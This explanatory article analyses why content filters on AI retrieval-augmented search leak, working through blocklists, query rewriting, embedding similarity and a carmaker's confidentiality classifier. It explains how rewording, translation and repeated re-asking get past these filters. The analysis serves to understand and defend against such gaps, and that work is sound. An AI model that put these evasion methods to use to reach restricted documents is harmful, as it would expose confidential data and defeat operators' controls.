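# Why content filters on AI document search leak: synonyms, paraphrase, Unicode encodings and other languages

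## How an AI assistant searches documents, and where filters sit

In an AI assistant built with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents that a search step has just fetched. A company can give such an assistant access to its handbooks, contracts and meeting notes without training a model on them, and the answers change when somebody edits the files. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to researchers at Facebook (now Meta), who introduced it in 2020 to reduce invented facts and to give models newer information than their training data held.

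Most document collections hold information that some users should not get, including salaries, customers' addresses and unannounced plans. Operators therefore put content filters around the search, such as word lists, trained classifiers and rules about who may read which file. Many of these filters leak. A user can get a request past them by rewording it, writing it in another language or using unusual characters, and the search still finds the same document. This can happen because designers build the search to match meaning across different wordings, while many filters respond to particular words or work well only in the languages their developers had in mind.

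### From question to answer

An employee might ask an AI assistant, "Are we moving to a new office next year?" The company's files include a memo, meant only for the facilities team, on the relocation of headquarters in March.

Long before the user asks the question, software cuts that memo and every other document into passages called chunks. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to the company's document-search service, gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks. At that setting, most of a long document is in the index twice. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

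The language model may first decide whether to search, as it does in OpenAI's file search tool for developers. The system may also rewrite the question. In one example from OpenAI's guide, a sentence asking for the height of the "main office building" becomes "primary office building height", which drops the polite opening and replaces "main" with a synonym the user never typed. *RAGSmith* (2025), a framework for choosing among RAG components, describes a method in which the model writes a short invented answer and the system searches with that. An older OpenAI tool, documented in *Assistants File Search*, split complicated questions into several searches and ran them in parallel. The text that reaches the search engine can therefore differ a good deal from the text that a filter checked.

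In an embedding search, the embedding model converts the query into a list of numbers *q*, and the retriever (the search component) compares it with the list *d* for each candidate chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the lists leaves only their direction. A result of 1 means they point the same way, and a result near 0 means the texts have little in common. The retriever ranks the chunks by this number and returns the few with the highest scores, called the top *k*.

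Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. OpenAI's guide compares the two methods on the question "When did we go to the moon?", with the following scores:

| Candidate sentence | Cosine similarity | Keyword similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 | 65% | 0% |
| Names Neil Armstrong as the first man there | 43% | 27% |
| Praises a moon cake | 28% | 40% |

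Keyword similarity here is the Jaccard index, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The only sentence that answers the question ranks first by cosine similarity but last by keyword similarity, below the sentence about cake. The relocation memo has much the same problem as the lunar landing sentence, because it uses "relocation" and "headquarters" where the employee wrote "moving" and "office".

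Exact matching is still useful for names and quoted terms, and Mu and colleagues describe hybrid search, which combines both methods, as the mainstream approach. A common way to merge the two ranked lists is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage a score of 1/(60 + *r*) for rank *r* in a list and adds its scores from both lists. *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU* (2026) describes a complete system running on a single chip, which merges up to 20 keyword hits and 30 embedding hits and keeps the top 30. A passage that ranks first in the embedding list but shares no word with the query scores 1/61. Only passages from the keyword list can match or beat that score, and there are at most 20 of them, so the passage is always among the 30 kept. Adding keyword search to this system would therefore not stop a reworded question from finding the memo.

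A reranker, a slower model that reads the query and a passage together, then scores each of the 30 candidates. The system drops those with low scores and passes at most seven to the language model, which uses them to answer the question.

The same search method works across languages. Developers train multilingual embedding models to place a sentence and its translation near each other, so a question in German can find a memo in English without translation. How near depends on the language. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) gave embedding models a sentence in one of more than 275 languages and two English sentences, a correct translation and a near copy with one change in meaning, such as an added negation. The models picked the correct translation more reliably in languages with more training text (on one of the test sets, the rank correlation between accuracy and amount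 of training text was about 0.77). Most office searches are easier than this test, because a model that misses a "not" can still find the relocation memo by its topic.

Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, that when a collection mixed English with a second language, most retrievers ranked unrelated English documents above the right document in the second language. When every document was in the same language, as when someone searches an English archive with a question in another language, the right document ranked much higher and the query's language made less difference.

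### Four places for a filter

An operator can check the query, the set of documents the search can reach, the retrieved passages, or the answer. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its filtering toolkit, describes input and output checks as the most common and classes topic control as an input check.

A query filter has access to the user's text and perhaps the earlier conversation, but not to the documents. If a user asks "Are we moving to a new office next year?", the filter cannot determine whether the collection holds a confidential memo or only a routine notice about new desks, so it has to allow or block the question based on the request alone. If it runs before the rewriting step, it does not have the actual search text either.

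A permission check limits which documents the assistant can search, based on the user's identity and the documents' labels. It does not depend on the wording of the request, so rewording cannot get around it. However, it works only if the labels match what the documents contain. If somebody has copied the March date into the minutes of a canteen meeting that all staff may read, the search can return those minutes.

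A filter on the fetched passages checks the text that the search found. It can detect the memo whatever the employee typed, and remove it before the language model receives it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in RAG systems, calls the retrieval stage the "last line of defense" before the model generates an answer.

An answer filter checks the finished reply. It can catch the name of the new building however the user phrased the question, if someone has set it to look for that name. But it can miss a reply such as "Yes, from March you will be across the river", which reveals the plan without using any of the memo's distinctive words.

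Where a rule should be enforced depends on what it forbids. Under a ban on a topic, the assistant should not discuss the move with anyone, whichever document the information comes from, so enforcement requires judging the meaning of requests, passages or answers. Under a limit on readers, the facilities team may have the memo and others may not, so enforcement depends on who is asking and how the owner has labelled the file. Permission checks do not stop the assistant from repeating gossip in documents that everybody may read, and content classifiers can miss a request for a restricted file because the request looks ordinary. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, build this into a simple model of a filtered assistant, in which unauthorised retrieval passes the classifiers on query and answer every time and a check on document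 access cuts it to 2 per cent. These percentages are assumptions that illustrate the argument, not measurements of any product.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 requests in a week. The assistant should refuse 50 of them under the company's rules, and 950 are legitimate. The query filter blocks 40 of the 50 and 19 of the 950 legitimate requests. Its catch rate is 40/50, or 80 per cent, and its false-alarm rate is 19/950, or 2 per cent. Papers usually call the catch rate "recall" or the "true-positive rate", and they call the false-alarm rate the "false-positive rate".

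Because legitimate requests are so much more common than attacks, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent means that 19 of the week's 59 refusals, almost a third, hit people who did nothing wrong. Many filters compute a score and block whatever exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and a filter that refuses everything catches 100 per cent of attacks. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) note this limitation in their own results in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*. Every request in their test was an attack, so their block rates don't show how often the filter would refuse legitimate requests.

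### When protected content gets out

A missed request is not yet a leak. Protected content gets out only if the filter lets the request through, the search still finds the document, and the answer discloses the content. Call these events *A*, *F* and *D*. The probability of a leak is the probability that all three happen to the same request:

P(leak) = P(*A* and *F* and *D*) = P(*A*) × P(*F* given *A*) × P(*D* given *A* and *F*)

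A query filter works on *A*. Restricting which documents can be searched, or removing passages after the search, keeps the document from the model and so lowers *F*. An answer filter lowers *D*. Finding a document and disclosing it are separate events because an assistant may be allowed to use a text that it must not reveal in full. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines protected knowledge as content that may support an answer within the limits of a disclosure policy.

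Li and colleagues score their tests similarly. They count a leak when a language model judging the request allows it, the answer contains the planted personal detail, and the filter on the answer doesn't flag it. They record separately whether the search found the document. Few studies track content all the way to the user. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 118 papers on protecting RAG systems by what their experiments measured. Only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it.

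*A*, *F* and *D* are not independent, because the wording of a request affects all three. Measuring them separately and multiplying the results can therefore give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, 10 of the 50 forbidden requests pass the filter. Suppose the company reruns all 50 with the filter off and the assistant discloses something protected in 15 cases. Under independence, a fifth of those 15, or three, would leak with the filter on. But with the same 80 per cent catch rate, the actual number could be anywhere from zero, if none of the ten requests that pass are among the 15, to ten, if all of them are.

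Both extremes have plausible causes. A good paraphrase removes the words that trigger a filter but keeps the meaning that the search uses, so the requests that pass the filter are also the ones that find the memo. A garbled translation may also pass the filter but return nothing useful.

Stacking several filters helps less when they miss the same attacks. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends safeguards at every stage because no single one is enough. In a model by Darapaneni and colleagues, three layers stop 60, 70 and 50 per cent of one kind of attack, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6 per cent, gets through. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that this multiplication fails when the layers are built on the same model family, because such layers tend to miss the same attacks. If the query filter cannot parse Telugu in Latin letters, the answer filter probably cannot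 either. Buying the second filter from another company may help less than expected, since *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that models from different providers also make correlated errors.

### Innocent rewording and deliberate probing

Some leaks involve no bad intent. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details of an identifiable patient. Rewording can also be innocent. An employee who gets a refusal about the new office may ask which building her team will be in next spring because she has to arrange parking. An adaptive user, who changes the next question in response to a refusal or partial answer, may type the same sentence to get at the memo, so a query filter receives identical text from both.

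The average catch rate is a fair guide to how well a filter works against people who ask once, in whatever words come to mind. But someone who keeps rewording a request needs only one version to pass. If each attempt independently had a 20 per cent chance of passing the filter, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Real attempts are hardly independent. Near copies of a blocked request will mostly fail too, while someone who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than the formula predicts.

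Li and colleagues' test shows how much a few extra tries can matter. Their judge blocked 77 per cent of the requests in Swahili, but they had written three versions of the request for each document. With only the answer filter running, Swahili requests could draw protected details out of 17 documents. For 7 of those 17, or 41 per cent, the judge let through at least one version that worked. Li and colleagues conclude that the overall block rate overstates the protection of the documents that actually leak. They are right, but repetition alone could explain the gap, because two independent tries against a 77 per cent block rate would also succeed about 41 per cent of the time.

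## A word list in front of a meaning-based search

The simplest query filter is a blocklist, which refuses any query containing a word or pattern on a list. One rewording is often enough to get past it. Suppose a company wants to keep pay confidential and blocks queries containing "salary", "salaries" or "payroll". Its index holds a page of salary bands for engineers, which managers use when they make job offers.

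Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the problem. In this invented example, the page's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and four queries have the embeddings below. Each embedding has length 1 after rounding, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. For "what do engineers earn", it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.33 = 0.94.

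| Query | Embedding | Similarity to the salary page | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "engineer salaries" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | blocks |
| "what do engineers earn" | (0.8, 0.5, 0.33) | 0.94 | allows |
| "holiday calendar" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | allows |
| "payroll software is down" | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.22 | blocks |

Both pay questions are very close to the salary page, so the search returns it for either of them unless several other pages are closer. The word list blocks only one of these questions. It also blocks the query about crashed payroll software, although that query is further from the salary page than the one about holidays.

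The word list groups queries by spelling, while the retriever groups them by meaning. The two pay questions have a similarity of 0.88 but share no words, counting "engineer" and "engineers" as different words. A blocklist therefore can't match a query that shares no word with it, which is the weakness of keyword search that *CeQe* (2026) sets out to fix.

Companies widen the gap between the filter and the search when they improve the search. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that its staff typed "PAA" where the documents had "Prisma Access Agent". The company's *Bridging the Language Gap* describes how its engineers built a dictionary of such synonyms, used it to expand both documents and queries, and ran an embedding search alongside. Each step makes the search more useful but also gives users more ways to reach a page without typing its official name.

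### Longer lists and their cost

Adding words to the list closes some gaps but not all of them. With "earn", "wage" and "pay" on the list, the filter blocks the second query in the table. A company whose search uses a synonym dictionary can load the same dictionary into the filter. This would help whoever writes the list, because the dictionary may contain aliases that an outsider would hardly guess. In Palo Alto Networks' dictionary, for example, "PAA" also stands for "Jupiter". But an embedding model has no dictionary to copy, because its similarities come from training and extend to phrases that nobody has written down.

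Stemming cuts words back to a common root, so a single entry covers "salary", "salaries" and "salaried", but not "earn", which has a different root. Patterns are more flexible because they can require a job title followed within a few words by "earn", "make" or "get", which is much safer than blocking "make" everywhere. But each pattern covers only a form of question that its author thought of. Neither "Could a senior developer here afford to rent in Zurich?" nor "What figure goes in the offer letter for a new engineer?" contains a word for pay. To stop these questions by their words, the company would have to block "afford" and "offer".

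False alarms also add up. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 weekly requests, adding "pay" to the list catches five more of the 50 forbidden requests but also blocks 40 more legitimate ones that use the word to ask about invoices, expenses or parking. The catch rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 2 to about 6 per cent. The filter now refuses 104 requests a week, 59 of them legitimate.

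The US Defense Department ran into this problem in early 2025, when it removed material on diversity from its websites. Officials told reporters for MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025) that the department relied largely on a blind search for dozens of key words. A program added "DEI" to the web address of each story or photo that contained one, which led to its removal. According to Fortune (2025), the photos marked for removal included service members with the surname Gay and the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, apparently because the files contained the word "gay". The officials said they erred on the side of removal because senior leaders could have lost their jobs over a post left up by mistake. People who maintain a company's blocklist may feel a milder form of the same pressure, because a leak is more likely to get them into trouble than a colleague's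 unanswered question about payroll software.

### What the cloud platforms match

The word filters that large cloud providers sell are fairly literal. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock service, describes an exact match against users' prompts and the model's responses. A customer can add up to 10,000 items of one to three words each. "What do engineers earn" has four words, so the customer could not list that question even after finding it in the logs.

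Google's Gemini Enterprise assistant can match a banned term as a simple string or as a whole word. In the example from Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant*, banning "Hello" as a simple string rejects both "Hello world" and "Helloworld", while banning it as a whole word rejects only the first. Neither setting works well for the pay example. Banning "pay" as a simple string would also block "payload" and "repayment", while banning it as a whole word would let "payroll" through. A ban on "salary" misses "salaries" under either setting, because the plural changes the last letter.

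Microsoft lets customers of its Azure OpenAI service create lists of up to 10,000 terms, each entered as an exact match or a regular expression, a notation for text patterns. It recommends these lists for terms specific to a customer's situation and considers its configurable content filters, which judge meaning, sufficient for most moderation. AWS suggests its word filters for profanity and for the names of competitors and products. Using such a list to keep a whole subject confidential goes beyond the vendors' examples.

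Where the filter runs also matters. The salary page contains the word "salary", so the company's short list would catch it if the filter ran on the passages that the search returns. Bedrock doesn't run it there. AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* states that the filters cover only the user's input and the generated response. An employee can ask what engineers earn and get the reply "Senior engineers are in band 4, from 80,000 to 95,000 euros." Neither the question nor the reply contains a listed word, and the filter never checks the page, which does. Running the list on passages would prevent this leak, but it would also withhold the manual for the payroll software.

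### When a model rewrites the query after the check

The rewriting step described earlier can come after the filter. AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* describes a design that filters the prompt before retrieval, so the filter doesn't check any words that a model adds during retrieval.

The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) explains that designers add this step because users' queries are short, ambiguous and often phrased differently from the documents that answer them. It cites a finding that rewriting helps most where queries and documents are least alike. A question about pay that avoids the word "salary" is such a case. A rewriter could easily turn "what do engineers earn" into "engineer salary bands", and the assistant would then search for a word that the company forbids its users to type.

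In an example from Microsoft's *Rewrite queries with semantic ranker in Azure AI Search*, a model turns the query "newer hotel near the water with a great restaurant" into five alternatives, such as "new waterfront hotels with top-rated eateries". Four of the five contain "waterfront", which the user never typed, so a list that banned that word would pass the original query and block most of the rewrites. None of the five contains "restaurant" as a whole word, because the model wrote "restaurants", "eateries" or "dining" instead, so a whole-word ban on "restaurant" would block only the original.

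Checking queries after they are rewritten helps, but the operator still has to check the original query, because Azure searches with both. Azure rewrites queries inside the search service and returns the new ones only under a debugging option that Microsoft advises against using in production. An operator who wants to filter the rewritten queries may therefore have to run the rewriting step separately.

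Rewriting queries can also cause false alarms, because rewriters add words the user may not have had in mind. In an example from Cloudflare, whose search service offers a similar feature, a user asks how to make something work when an API call (a request from one program to another) keeps failing. The rewritten query includes "authentication headers" and "rate limiting". If "authentication" were on the list, the filter would refuse the query because of a word the model added.

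### How often the reworded question still finds the page

The 0.94 similarity in the example is invented. Real retrievers lose some accuracy when the wording changes, so some reworded questions that pass the filter will fail to retrieve the page.

Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, had a language model paraphrase the sentences in nine standard English tests of embeddings, which measure how closely a model's similarity scores match human ratings. The word edits amounted to about 80 per cent of a sentence's length, but the same language model then rated the paraphrases 4.26 out of 5 for closeness in meaning. On average, five embedding models lost between 1.7 and 5.1 points out of 100. This is a small loss for such a large change in wording, and a word list would probably have lost most of its matches.

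Rewording a query worsens search results more than that. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) reworded queries for eight embedding retrievers and measured the change in nDCG@10, a score that rises as the right passages move nearer the top of the first ten results. On MS MARCO, a test set whose queries average six words, replacing one word with a synonym cut the score by 22 to 27 per cent, and paraphrasing the whole query cut it by 13 to 20 per cent. On HotpotQA, where queries average almost 18 words, paraphrasing cut the score by only about 3 per cent. The researchers suggest that a longer query has other words to convey its meaning when one changes. Typical questions to an office assistant are probably between these two lengths.

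These drops overstate how often a document becomes unreachable. When there is one right passage, it scores 1 in first place, 1/log₂3 (about 0.63) in second and 0.5 in third. If the right passage started in first place for every query and fell to second for two thirds of them, the average score would drop by about a quarter, but every right passage would still be in the top ten. An assistant that passes several passages to its language model would then disclose just as much as before. The software that chose the synonyms also made some poor choices, such as changing "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", where a person would more likely have written "released".

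Keyword search handles rewording less well than embedding search. In tests of the document-search system *DocRetriever* (2026), rephrasing queries reduced the performance of keyword retrievers by about 8 per cent and that of an embedding retriever by about 4 per cent. The difference was much larger in *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), which tested search over a curated collection. Its keyword search returned something for 99.6 per cent of paraphrased questions but missed the needed text for 64.4 per cent of them. An embedding search over the same documents recovered much of the loss. Keyword search behind a blocklist would therefore leak less to people who reword their questions, but it would also work less well for everyone else.

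Even when an embedding search works well, two versions of a question can bring back different documents. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, compared the top five Wikipedia passages retrieved for paraphrases of the same question. The overlap averaged 27 to 52 per cent, depending on the test set. This is the Jaccard index again, applied to passages instead of words, so two lists of five that share three passages overlap by 3/7, or 43 per cent. On average, paraphrases shared roughly two to three and a half passages out of five. The overlap may be low partly because Wikipedia has many passages that could answer the same question, whereas the company has one page of salary bands. Rewording a question can also either lose a confidential page or find it, so an employee whose first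 question misses the page may reach it by asking again in other words.

Some rewordings do defeat the search. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) tested embedding search on farming advice. The top-ten success rate was 97 per cent on safety questions, which used precise chemical codes and variety names like those in the documents. It was 9.3 per cent on farmers' everyday questions, which described symptoms such as yellowing leaves when the documents named the virus. Matching those symptoms to the virus takes expert knowledge, whereas "earn" and "salary" are much easier to match.

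Meaning-based search is also less reliable when many documents are similar. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026), an industrial study, found that when questions used synonyms and changed verbs, the right passage appeared among the first four results only 19 per cent of the time, less than half the rate for accurately worded questions. The researchers attribute this to the many near-identical procedures in the collection. A company with separate salary pages for each country and year might see the same effect, but that would do little to prevent a leak. An employee who asks about Germany and gets the salary bands for Austria has still received confidential pay data.

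### Where a word list works

A blocklist is reliable when the secret is an exact string, such as a password, account number or access key. If an administrator has pasted a password into a shared document, anyone who wants to use it needs the exact characters, so a paraphrase discloses nothing useful. A filter that checks answers for the password will block it however the user phrases the question, as long as the model writes it in the listed form. According to Microsoft's documentation, a new term takes effect in about five minutes, so an operator can block a leaked password before anyone has tracked down every copy.

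A word list also works well for fixed identifiers in queries. The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes embedding search as weak on serial numbers, rare names and other exact terms, because compressing a text into one set of numbers blurs such details. Someone looking for contract 48213 will often have to type the number, and then the list catches it. For identifiers, the filter should check the user's original words, since Microsoft warns that its query rewriting may drop product codes and other identifiers.

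A word list only partly protects code names. A ban on "Heron" blocks questions and answers that name Project Heron, though it also blocks harmless text if anything else in the company is called Heron. It misses questions about "the new product the Berlin team is working on" and any nickname for the project that isn't on the list.

People's names look like identifiers, but several people often share one. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off conversations about "David Mayer", and 404 Media found the same behaviour for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. A press report in the AI Incident Database traced it to a hard-coded filter on the model's output that the names triggered in any context. According to the Deccan Herald, OpenAI said a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" to protect privacy. Zittrain had recently written about ChatGPT in *The Atlantic*,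 and the filter could not distinguish a question about that article from a request for his private details.

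## A carmaker's filter for confidential questions

A list of code names catches questions that contain a listed name, but many confidential questions contain none. A small language model trained on examples of confidential and harmless questions can instead judge a new question by its meaning. Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, built such a filter with engineers from the Korean car industry. It caught almost every confidential question that named a project but, judging by their figures, slightly under half of those that didn't.

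### Questions that leave the company

The filter is part of an assistant that helps engineers write reports on crash safety. The assistant searches test reports, meeting reports, a textbook and a set of reports prepared in advance, and a language model under the company's control writes the answer. The assistant can also request a technical background document from GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs. Anything sent to GPT-4o leaves the company, and the question itself can be confidential. For example, an engineer who asks why a door bracket has to move reveals that something is wrong with its current position.

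The filter therefore checks each question first. If it classifies the question as safe, GPT-4o writes the background document. Otherwise the assistant skips that step and answers from internal material. The filter does not use the asker's identity, so it does not control which employee may read what.

At the carmaker, the question is itself the protected content, so it leaks as soon as the filter lets it through, regardless of what the search finds or the answer says. False alarms do less harm there, because the engineer loses only the background document and still gets an answer. But a filter that keeps documents from some employees must also recognise a confidential subject from the question alone, so the study's results on that problem apply there too. Protecting documents from employees may be harder, since an employee can ask for a secret without revealing any of it.

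### What the filter caught

The engineers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, to help write the questions from internal reports. They used separate prompts for general questions, confidential questions with a project name and confidential questions without one. The training set had 2,340 questions: 820 safe, 800 confidential with a project name and 720 confidential without. The engineers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, by continuing its training on these examples. The resulting filter outputs 0 for a confidential question and 1 for a safe one.

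The test set had 294 other questions, of which 103 were safe, 101 were confidential and named a project, and 90 were confidential but named none. Byun and colleagues report a catch rate of 99.01 per cent on the named questions and 74.35 per cent on all the confidential questions together. They don't give a figure for the unnamed questions, but it follows from the other two:

- Named questions caught: 99.01 per cent of 101 = 100
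- All confidential questions caught: 74.35 per cent of 191 = 142
- Unnamed questions caught: 142 − 100 = 42 of 90, or 47 per cent

The reported precision, which is the share of flagged questions that really are confidential, gives the number of false alarms. It was 97.93 per cent, or 142 of 145, so the filter wrongly flagged three safe questions. These counts also reproduce the reported accuracy of 82.31 per cent, since 142 + 100 correct decisions out of 294 is exactly that. The same arithmetic works for a human expert who judged the test questions:

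| | Filter | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential questions caught, of 191 | 142 | 146 |
| Those with a project name, of 101 | 100 | not reported |
| Those without a project name, of 90 | 42 | at least 45 |
| Safe questions flagged, of 103 | 3 | 11 |

A complete list of project names would have caught all 101 questions that named a project and none of the others. The trained model improved on such a list mainly by catching 42 of the questions that did not name a project, with three false alarms. It still let more than half of these unnamed questions through.

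The overall catch rate of 74 per cent depends on how many questions of each type the researchers put in the test. If four fifths of the confidential questions in daily use named no project, the same filter would catch about 57 per cent of them (0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 47). The 47 per cent comes from only 90 questions, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

### What the expert missed

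The expert caught 146 confidential questions, a catch rate of 76.44 per cent, and raised 11 false alarms, giving a precision of 92.99 per cent. If the expert caught all 101 named questions, the other 45 came from the 90 unnamed ones. The expert may have missed a few named questions and caught that many more unnamed ones, but a catch rate near 50 per cent for unnamed questions seems likely.

Byun and colleagues treat the expert's result as an upper bound for filters, although the filter was slightly more accurate overall (82.31 against 80.95 per cent). The expert was more cautious, flagging 12 more questions than the filter, four of them confidential and eight safe. Still, if someone who knows the field misses about half of the unnamed questions, a larger model or more training examples may not help much. Part of the difficulty seems to be deciding what is confidential when nothing in the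 text marks it.

The study's examples show how fine the distinction is between confidential and safe questions. The prompt for unnamed confidential questions includes "Why is reinforcement needed in the door hinge area?" as a model, because it implies a structural weakness. The filter's instructions list "What are some methods to increase the rigidity of a car chassis?" as safe, along with a request for cases of subframe failure and possible improvements. The hinge question reveals confidential information only if it refers to a particular car whose weakness is not yet public; otherwise it could come from a textbook. The filter's instructions are little help in telling these cases apart, because all four of their examples of forbidden questions name a vehicle, a project or the company.

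Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, describe the same problem in humanitarian data, where a hospital's coordinates may be harmless in one region but dangerous to publish in a war zone. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two cases, and a human reader may not be able to either.

People also disagree about how sensitive a text is when they can read all of it. For *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) had 677 people rate the privacy of 250 texts, such as emails, reviews and posts about mental health, on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.39 across all raters and averaged 0.54 between pairs. These ratings concern personal privacy, and engineers may agree more about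 trade secrets, where a company can write down what counts. Still, this disagreement makes it less surprising that one expert disagreed with the carmaker's labels so often.

### One expert and partly model-written questions

Some of the labels may be wrong. Each question's label appears to come from the prompt that produced it, and the prompt for unnamed questions told Claude to hint at internal information without asking for it directly. Claude may sometimes have hinted so faintly that the question revealed nothing, so the filter was right to pass it. Claude also wrote the "safe" questions from internal reports, so some of the expert's 11 false alarms could be questions that reveal more than their label suggests. Outsiders can't check the labels because the data are confidential under agreements with Hyundai Motor Company, according to *Secure Multifaceted-RAG* (2025), the journal version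 of the study.

One expert's score is also weak evidence of the best a person could do. Someone who had worked on the car in question might recognise that a bracket change was still secret. Byun and colleagues report only totals, so it is unclear whether the expert and the filter missed the same questions. If the expert caught 45 unnamed questions and the filter 42, together they could have caught anything from 45 to 87 of the 90. A combined figure near 45 would suggest that half of the questions are indistinguishable from harmless ones, while one near 87 would mean that most contain usable clues, with the expert and the filter catching different questions.

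The filter seems to behave differently outside its test set. To evaluate the whole assistant, the researchers ran it on 135 report topics from an expert's list, such as "Hinge crack formation in A-pillar" (the A-pillar is the roof support beside the windscreen). The filter flagged 101 of them, or 75 per cent. The topics have no labels, so the number of correct flags is unknown. The prompt for GPT-4o describes such a topic as a common engineering issue. If that is right, the filter's false-alarm rate on these topics was far above the 3 per cent in the test. The filter let the other 34 topics go to OpenAI's model, which would be a leak if they were confidential.

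The evidence also comes from one company and one specialism. The gap between questions that name a project and those that don't probably exists in most organisations, because a project name is an easy clue for any classifier. The 47 per cent figure is much less likely to hold elsewhere, because it depends on how subtle the questions without a project name are, and the prompt here asked for subtle ones.

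### Collecting real questions first

Byun and colleagues propose that a company first run the assistant on internal material alone, without the filter or the outside model, so that nothing leaves the company. During this period the company collects its employees' questions, which experts later label to train the filter. The filter then learns from questions people really ask, in the proportions in which they ask them, which avoids the problem of model-written examples.

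It does less for the unnamed questions, because somebody still has to label them. If one expert labels them all, the filter learns that expert's guesses. Using several labellers would help, as would asking the team that owns each project. In *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026), Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues trained a small classifier on a large model's privacy ratings and compared its ratings with those of the people in Meisenbacher and colleagues' survey. Its agreement with individual raters averaged 0.51, about the same as the agreement between two people, but its agreement with the average rating was 0.74. A small model can therefore come close to a group's average judgement even when the members disagree, at least on personal privacy.

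Labels also go out of date. A design change is secret only until the car launches, but a model trained before the launch will keep flagging questions about it afterwards. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter for prompts to coding assistants, avoids retraining by having a language model apply a written policy that the company can edit.

### Rewriting flagged questions

The other proposal is to rewrite flagged questions into safer versions and send those to the outside model. Byun and colleagues did not test this. Rewriting can't help with questions the filter misses, and 48 of the 49 it missed were unnamed.

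Rewriting may even create more confidential questions that don't name a project. The simplest way to make a question safer is to remove the project name, but the study still counts such questions as confidential without the name. Checking the new version with the same filter would offer little protection, because the filter lets through about half of these unnamed questions.

Several studies have found that removing names leaves much of the sensitive content in place. Loiseau and colleagues applied their classifier to European court cases and found that masking direct identifiers, such as names and passport numbers, lowered the average privacy score only from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Also masking indirect clues, such as age and profession, lowered it to 1.39. In *Ask Without Telling*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed names and numbers from 100 tasks before sending them to an outside model,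 then asked that model what each task was about. Its first guess was right 93 to 99 per cent of the time, almost as often as with the original text.

Wang and colleagues' own method disguises the whole task. For example, it turns a problem about sharing scarce medical supplies among hospitals into one about sharing computer chips among jobs in a data centre, and a local model translates the solution back. The outside model could almost never identify the original task. But they note that the method works poorly for knowledge questions, whose answers depend on the subject. The outside model can't explain why a door hinge needs reinforcing if the question it receives is about computer chips. For such questions they suggest a local knowledge base, which the carmaker's assistant already uses when the filter flags something.

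A company could also rewrite every question, flagged or not, so that protection doesn't depend on the filter catching it. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, trained a rewriter to remove private details that the task doesn't need, starting from the same small Qwen model that Byun and colleagues used. On general questions, at least one such detail survived in 8 per cent of its rewrites, compared with 90 per cent for a standard tool that masks names and other identifiers. Relevant details stay in by design. When a user asked how to tell a partner about her father's schizophrenia, the rewriter removed her money troubles and kept the diagnosis. The engineer's question about the bracket has no such unneeded detail to remove, because the engineer is asking about the fault itself.

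### Giving the filter more to go on

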